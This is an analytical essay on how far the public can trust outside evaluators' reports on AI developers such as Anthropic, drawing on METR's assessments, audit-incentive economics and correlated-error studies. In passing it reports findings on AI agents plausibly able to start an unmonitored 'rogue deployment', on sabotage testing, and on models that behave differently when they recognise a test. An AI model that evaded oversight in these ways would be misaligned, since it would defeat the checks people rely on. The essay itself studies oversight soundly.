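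Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
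|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa adds that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

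The public cannot fully check how METR got from these figures to its verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can re-examine the index, but its lowest estimate is 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, and some of METR's reasons for preferring a figure near 2 were redacted.

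The access still produced something the public could use, a comparison that required both the published and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the version published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

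### The developer and the public

Anthropic can read METR's full reasoning, so it can reject one step and keep the rest. But most of the facts came from Anthropic's own files and should already have informed its confidence, so METR mainly gives the company a second analysis of them. The public starts with fewer facts and may learn more from the verdict, but has to take much of it on trust.

Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and the redacted evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. A reader who could see the evidence would become about 95% confident, but the public reader knows only that the evaluator endorses the claim. If the reader thinks the evaluator reaches the right verdict 85% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, then the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and the reader should be 85% confident. Unless the evaluator says how strong the hidden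 evidence was, the reader would be just as confident if it were flimsy. The evaluator's 85% accuracy is also a guess, since outsiders have little record of how often evaluators' verdicts on hidden evidence turn out to be right.

For its investigation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the public conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. The public report is therefore of little use to an outside reader judging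 one company's safety case, while that company has a private report about its own models.

### What a redaction statement should contain

Public readers can still judge a redacted report to some extent if the evaluator describes what is missing. METR set out its approach to transparency in October 2026. In the engagements published under that approach, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The second disclosure is more useful, because the length of a redaction may have little to do with how much it affects the verdict.

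METR's earlier work contains good examples of how to report redactions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its GPT-5 evaluation: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions were material to METR's disagreements with the report. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact.

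The statement can be brief when there is little to report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but redacted nothing, and that no conclusion changed while the company checked the text. METR had to disclose more for the November assessment, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same investigation, METR could state that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

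A statement about redactions may not cover evidence that was never in the draft. One example is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026. Anthropic had relied on non-public evidence without marking any specific redactions, and METR did not review the decision to leave that evidence out. A reader who saw "no redactions" might wrongly conclude that all the evidence was public.

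For the invented case, an adequate statement might read:

> The developer could remove non-public information but could not change our conclusions. It removed transcripts of the three puzzles the model came closest to solving because they might help attackers, and we accept that reason. Our finding that the model solves 5 puzzles does not depend on these transcripts, but our doubt about whether better tools would raise the score does. After reading them, we were more worried than we would have been from the published results alone. We asked for the training records and did not receive them.

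The remark that the transcripts made the evaluators more worried is the most valuable part, and published statements often lack anything like it. Readers can use it to judge whether they should be more or less worried than the public evidence suggests, and it reveals almost nothing confidential.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks that the discussion of outside evaluators puts too much emphasis on verification. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in her own name. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of humanity losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about this risk. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She concludes that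 outsiders should focus less on checking a structured safety case and more on producing new evidence, as scientists do, and that they should publish as much of it as possible.

Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy and test them, which they seldom manage in private because sharing secrets with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra admits full transparency is impossible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. She still believes a careful reader could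 interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

The review of DeepMind's scheming case supports her first premise, since the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could assess the claim. But vagueness is a reason to make developers write more precise claims, as well as a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. A claim such as "The model solves fewer than 12 of these 40 puzzles" is precise enough to verify. New evidence also has to bear on some claim before it can help anyone decide whether to deploy a model.

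Her case for publication is harder to reconcile with events six weeks later, when her own organisation had to publish its acceleration assessment without most of its best evidence. If METR had insisted on publishing everything it relied on, Anthropic would probably have shown it less. Confidential access also led to the 2025 correction about training pressure, which improved Anthropic's report even though METR could not publish the company's checklist answers. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information should stay confidential because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

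The strength of that last argument depends on the subject. Cotra wants competitors to copy what they read, which is mostly a benefit if they copy methods of monitoring or alignment training. But publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the problem METR was measuring if competitors copied it. A developer therefore has a fairly good reason to keep training methods confidential, and a weaker one for withholding a monitor's error rate or a list of past incidents. The developer also has an obvious interest in calling merely embarrassing material dangerous to publish. An evaluator who has seen the material can say whether the reason is genuine, as METR did in 2025. In November, by Brinsa's account, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

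A confidential review can carry as much weight as a public one in a decision inside the company, because the decision-maker can read all of it. Cotra's argument is strongest when outsiders have to rely on the safety case.

### When the evaluator's name does the work

Shlegeris suggests checking whether a report's conclusion relied on facts that the report does not state. If an evaluator publishes a plain fact, readers need only believe that it is not lying, but if it publishes "based on private facts, things look ok", they must also trust its judgement. The evaluator's reputation can then lead people to trust company claims that nobody outside can check, including some that the evaluator could not check either. For example, METR considered it appropriate to redact Anthropic's effective compute estimates and agreed with the conclusion that they supported, but it had not been able to verify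 them. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed with the report will think it confirmed the estimates.

METR has had to correct such an impression before. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the laboratories and no formal expectation that they would inform deployment. Gyges (2026) goes much further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, finding the suggestion that an embedded METR team could check Anthropic so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Part of his case is that METR lacks independence, which concerns its incentives more than its access. The accusation of bad faith is hard to reconcile with a published statement that the company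 removed most of the best evidence, since a firm that wanted only the appearance of oversight would have tried to prevent that statement. His worry about appearances is still reasonable, because most people will hear about the verdict and few will read the statement.

Even close readers can be too confident about what redacted evidence shows. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. METR did call the redacted evidence its most informative, but it also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Mowshowitz also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators or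 a regulator with subpoena power could weigh the evidence themselves, without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, and would no longer have to rely on METR's reputation.

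## Discounting for the evaluator's incentives

An evaluator that has seen everything may still understate its findings because it has something to lose. The most familiar reason is money. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out that in audit markets the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor and receives its report. They cite the economists Strobl and Xia, who compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake, which suggests that the hope of repeat work matters as well as the fee.

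An evaluator that takes no money may still fear losing access, since it can't test the next unreleased model without the developer's consent. Social ties can also bias an evaluation without anyone intending to mislead. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

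The developer can also shape what readers see, whatever the evaluator's motives. It can stop a report it dislikes if it has a veto over publication, and it can avoid an evaluator it expects to be strict if it chooses who does the evaluation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A refusal may have an innocent reason and is much weaker evidence than a failed test, but it means readers see results only from evaluators the developer accepted.

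### Softened and selected reports

In the earlier example, safe models pass the outside test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 30%. Suppose the evaluator reports every favourable finding as it stands but softens a fraction s of its unfavourable findings into favourable ones. Then

likelihood ratio of a favourable report = (0.95 + 0.05s) / (0.30 + 0.70s).

If s is 20%, the ratio is 0.96 / 0.44, or 2.18, compared with 3.17 for an honest evaluator. If s is 50%, it is 0.975 / 0.65, or 1.5.

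Selective reporting can weaken the evidence just as much, even when the evaluators are honest. Suppose the developer commissions three independent reports and shows only the most favourable. A safe model will almost always get at least one favourable report, but a dangerous model will also get one about 66% of the time (1 − 0.70³), so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5.

| What the reader receives | Dangerous models that get a favourable report | Likelihood ratio of a favourable report | Confidence, starting from 80% |
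|---|---|---|---|
| One honest report | 30% | 3.17 | 93% |
| One report, 20% softening | 44% | 2.18 | 90% |
| One report, 50% softening | 65% | 1.5 | 86% |
| The best of three honest reports | 66% | 1.5 | 86% |

The loss in the last row comes from hiding the other two reports. If the developer had to publish all three and two were unfavourable, the three together would count about 62 to 1 against the claim. A reader who sees one favourable report therefore needs to know how many the developer commissioned. A developer can make this clear by naming its evaluators before the tests begin and committing to publish whatever they find.

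An unfavourable report still counts 14 to 1 against the claim when the evaluator softens some of its unfavourable findings. If it softens 20% of them, a safe model gets an unfavourable report 4% of the time instead of 5%, and a dangerous model 56% of the time instead of 70%. Both figures fall by a fifth, so the ratio between them stays the same. This assumes that the evaluator softens false alarms and correct alarms at the same rate. If it mostly softens its weakest findings, the remaining unfavourable reports should count for more than 14 to 1.

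If the developer commissions one report and can veto its publication, a published favourable report still has a ratio of 3.17, because suppressing unfavourable reports doesn't turn bad findings into good ones. If no report appears, that counts against the claim, but only for readers who know that a test took place, and less strongly if the developer might have had other reasons not to publish. The threat of a veto can also lead an evaluator to soften its draft, which makes a favourable report weaker evidence.

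Better testing can't fully compensate for softening. Even with a perfect test, an evaluator that softened a fraction s of its unfavourable findings would give that fraction of dangerous models a favourable report, so the ratio could not exceed 1 / s, which is 5 when s is 20%.

### When alarm pays

Outsiders can also gain from bad news, because an alarming finding attracts attention and perhaps donations, and can justify giving them a larger role. flyingpenguin's blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* makes this accusation about METR's brief on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR ended the brief by saying that real validation needs deep access to a company's internal systems. The blogger replies that the vendor is accountable for an old and well-understood failure, but that presenting the same failure as new and invisible from outside justifies giving the evaluator more access and a standing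 role. The motive is plausible, but METR would have had the same reason to ask for access if its finding was correct.

Exaggeration can weaken an evaluator's reports as evidence more than softening does. If an evaluator turns only 10% of its favourable findings into unfavourable ones, the strength of an unfavourable report against the claim falls from 14:1 to about 5:1. At 20%, it falls to about 3:1. The drop is this large because an honest evaluator fails only 5% of safe models, and 10% exaggeration almost triples that figure.

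Exaggeration is also easier to catch, because the developer has the model, the records and a strong motive to find mistakes in an unfavourable report. Hardly anyone with similar access has a motive to attack a favourable one. An unfavourable finding that the developer has examined and failed to refute should therefore keep most of its original weight.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The softening rates are invented, but Duflo and colleagues measured how much incentives change real audit reports in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator.

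The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator certified the audit teams, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

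The researchers worked with the regulator for two years. They took 473 plants and changed the system for a randomly chosen half of them:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

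Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements, or back-checks, at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of airborne particle readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the back-checks were. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

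The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors had been reporting pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the change removed about 0.21 of that, or nearly 70%. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement didn't come merely from better auditors joining the scheme.

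The plants' actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely imposed its most severe penalties on plants slightly over the limit but usually did on plants more than ten times over.

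These results give a rough estimate of how much evidence a favourable report provided. Under the old system, about 44% of true readings exceeded the limit, and auditors passed roughly 29 of every 44 such readings. If they never failed a clean reading, a favourable report had a likelihood ratio of 44 / 29, or about 1.5, the same as for the invented evaluator that softens half of its bad findings. With the new incentives and the same share of true violations, the ratio would be about 8.

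### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same evaluators can report differently when the way they are hired and overseen changes. A reader should ask who chose the evaluator, who pays it and who checks its work before asking whether its staff seem honest. Formal safeguards offer little reassurance if nobody repeats the measurements.

The four changes in Gujarat also depended on one another. The researchers tested them together and couldn't measure each one's effect, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They argue that auditors would have pocketed a higher fee without back-checks, and that back-checks alone would have been weak because auditors known for leniency would still have won business. An AI evaluator with independent funding may still have a reason to be lenient if the developer decides whether to invite it back.

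Much of the design could be used in the invented case. Developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign the evaluator, and a second evaluator would repeat a random fifth of the puzzles on the same version of the model. The second score would show whether the first evaluator had reported its score honestly.

Judgements about misalignment are harder to back-check than pollution readings. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an agreed way to measure it, but Cotra points out that evaluators of misalignment lack settled methods. Two honest reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same documents, so disagreement between them would be weak evidence that either had softened its findings.

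Random assignment is also harder with few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and each needed only about three days a year at a plant, but learning how a frontier AI company works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a lot about its client. That would save effort but also give social ties more time to form.

Accurate reports alone did not clean up the plants. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Likewise, an accurate report about an AI model makes the model safer only if the developer, or somebody with power over the developer, acts on it.

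The effect of incentives on AI evaluators may differ in size from the effect in Gujarat. Auditors there sold cheap reports in a competitive market that everyone involved considered unreliable. A research organisation that publishes its methods and depends on its reputation has much more to lose from a false report. Still, the experiment shows how large the effect can be, which is a good reason to measure it elsewhere.

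### How relationships shaped METR's *Frontier Risk Report*

No comparable experiment exists for AI evaluators, but METR has described some of the pressures it faced when it investigated four AI companies in early 2026. It acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the investigation and smaller decisions during it.

The clearest example is that companies could leave silently. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information in the report, it could withdraw at any time for any reason. Readers who see four names can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. This could bias a conclusion about the industry, because a company with unusually bad results had the most reason to leave. It did not turn any bad finding about the companies that stayed into a good one.

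METR mentioned a company's redactions only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date for notice, not approval, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. That test is reasonable when applied to every claim, but it biases the report if METR would have kept a flattering claim with equally weak support. METR's account doesn't show whether this happened. If METR dropped only weak criticisms, the remaining ones are more reliable, but the absence of further criticism is weaker evidence in the developer's favor than it seems.

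METR stands by its conclusions and considered the process an improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit certain reports for approval. It also said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A reader commenting beneath the summary thought METR had described the limits of all voluntary evaluation, in which the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That imbalance is a reason to discount favourable findings, but evaluators who disclose nothing may face the same pressure, so METR's candour is not a reason to discount its findings more than theirs.

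### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic announced terms that address several of these pressures. It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

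The terms on publication are a larger change. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

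These terms may not apply to everything METR has since published about Anthropic, because each publication comes with its own statement of what the company could do.

| Publication | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of AI research acceleration, 5 November | Could redact any non-public information |
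| Summary of the Claude Mythos 5.2 test, 9 November | Could review and edit the summary |

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the first of these under an earlier agreement and expected different terms in future. For the second, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The third concerns a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. METR (2026) drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR had made the observations by 23 September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's sign-off protects against wording it thinks is false, but protects less against changes of emphasis it finds tolerable.

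The terms also leave room for selection bias, because Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. It works with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with others. Several evaluators can provide a fuller picture if all of them publish, but if only some do, readers may see only the most favorable reports.

Accenture's position is closer to the old system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the firm to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy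 AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting models like Anthropic's. It may do excellent work, but the payment alone is a reason to discount its favourable findings more than METR's.

### The dispute over METR's independence

A month before Anthropic announced the terms, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators such as METR and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check. His most serious objection rests on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

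The October terms don't remove these ties. METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Readers can then apply a discount, but they can't tell from the disclosure how large it should be. A stronger remedy would be to assign staff without close ties to the company under review, or to have an outside firm examine METR's conflicts, as Gyges proposes.

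The social world he describes could also bias evaluators towards alarm. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many people in the movement worry about catastrophe from AI. The same ties could make an evaluator both too friendly to a company and too pessimistic about its technology, so critics need to specify which findings they expect the ties to distort.

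Gyges's case is weaker on money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept many free tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for testing models, so losing them would hurt. Gyges also traces an indirect link through Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient helped fund the organisation from which METR emerged, and later funded a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but concedes he can't prove it. A donor several steps away has much less influence over a particular report than a client who can refuse to pay for it.

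He also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This difference limits how much METR can examine more than it affects how honestly METR reports. Six people may be able to check one well-defined claim in a safety case, but they can't watch a whole company. Their report supports that claim and provides little evidence about the rest of the company.

His objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The new publication rights protect a report METR has already written, but METR still needs Anthropic's consent to write the next one. Cotra's view that outsiders should focus less on verification supports Gyges's complaint about the comparison with banks, though she wasn't replying to him. If she is right, nobody should treat METR's presence at Anthropic as supervision.

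The best evidence in METR's favour is its record of criticism. In May 2026, four months before Gyges wrote, METR (2026) published a review finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about overall risk. An evaluator wholly under Anthropic's influence would be very unlikely to publish this. But even an evaluator that softened half of its unfavourable findings would publish the other half unsoftened, so one severe review can't show that METR rarely softens its findings.

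A defender of METR might put its softening rate at 5% and a critic at 50%. In the invented test, a favourable report would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.84 for the defender and 1.5 for the critic. If both started at 80% confidence, they would end at 92% and 86%. Someone unsure between the two rates can use their average, weighted by how probable each seems. The disagreement matters much more for a stronger test. If only 1% of dangerous models passed, the defender's ratio would be 16 and the critic's 1.9.

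Neither side can currently establish the true rate, because the public doesn't know which findings METR considered and left out. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat a random sample of METR's work and compare its findings with METR's first drafts and published reports. Anthropic could permit this without revealing any more to the public.

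## Finding the errors that outside and internal tests share

Repeating an evaluator's work can show whether the evaluator reported its findings honestly, but it won't expose a mistake that both teams make. An outside body might borrow the developer's prompts or choose the same flawed benchmark, and the two reports would agree because they contain the same error. Software engineers ran into this problem forty years ago, when they hoped several separately written programs would protect them from the mistakes in any one of them.

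### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Airbus used a similar approach, with a pair of programs, in the flap controls of its A310.

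In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

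Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, even though the programmers were 3,000 miles apart. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

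Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment as a small, casual classroom exercise with too little testing. They said that their own study at UCLA had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, so its programmers had less room to differ. The best evidence in the dispute came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group examined 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

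Knight and Leveson studied one small program, and their conclusion was narrower than the critics supposed. They said that reliability estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic, not that N-version programming never works. Their reply also cites a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They think that people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs, which is a reason to examine outside testers closely too.

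Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models from several companies to write 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

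Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a trio with majority voting failed on 131. A vote can outweigh a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share. Likewise, an outside test can be well worth having even if it overlaps with another test, but anyone who treats the two as independent will be too confident.

### What AI tests can share

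A shared cause of error is one fault that makes several tests produce the same wrong result. The table lists seven that can affect both a developer's tests and an outside evaluator's.

| What the tests share | How both can go wrong | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Mistakes in the answer key distort both scores. | Have experts re-mark the questions that every model fails, and write some new ones. |
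| Elicitation methods | Both teams miss the same ability. | Run each team's tasks with the other team's prompts and tools. |
| Threat model | Neither team tests a route to harm that is missing from the list. | Ask the outsider to write its own list before it reads the developer's. |
| AI graders from one family | Both graders accept or reject the same wrong answers. | Compare both with a sample that people have marked. |
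| Information from the developer | One false statement misleads both teams. | Trace each important fact to its source and check some against original records. |
| Staff with the same training | Both teams overlook the same kind of flaw. | Give both teams a model with a planted flaw. |
| A model that recognises tests | The model behaves well in both tests and differently in use. | Compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. |

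The simplest shared error is a flawed answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models on a public set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 of the questions, all 37 models were marked wrong. On one of these, they all chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

Shared threat models are harder to notice because the tests based on them may look different. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research inside the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the Institute found no sabotage. The Institute built its own scenarios but cited an earlier Anthropic risk report as one source for the threat, and it tested no other route to harm. Anthropic's next risk report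 named eight routes, two of which concern safety research. The Institute's result therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about those two, but neither organisation's work would cover a ninth route that both had missed.

Errors in a developer's information can enter a review even when the reviewers reason well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the same model, describes one such error. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. This was the right way to respond to an admitted mistake, but METR could do so only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

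The evidence on whether staff with the same training make the same errors is mostly indirect. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with the others. Planting flaws in models would make it possible to measure directly how often AI evaluators miss the same ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that researchers already train models with hidden objectives or behaviours for study. Suppose a developer's team and an outside team each missed 30% of the planted flaws. If their errors were independent, both teams would miss about 9% of the flaws. If both missed the same 25%, the outside team would catch only a sixth of the flaws the developer missed.

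### How often AI graders make the same mistakes

People can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, so testers often have a language model grade the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

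Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade others. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so the graders overrated weaker models, especially those related to them. They underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers that differed from their own. Underrating is the more dangerous error when a safety case argues that a model is incapable of causing harm. If a developer and an outside body both use the same older model to grade a new one, both may underestimate what the new model can do.

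Graders from other companies don't reliably solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarise the overlap with a standard formula:

effective number of graders = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The researchers made ten graders out of five small open models by prompting each model in two ways. These ten had a correlation of 0.206, which made them worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The three together were worth about 1.4. The figure describes how much independent information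 the graders provide, and doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

Among the frontier models in the study, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models, so changing supplier made almost no difference to how many errors the models shared. The correlation between frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a group of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed group. Weak graders are therefore more useful for finding shared errors than for deciding the correct answer.

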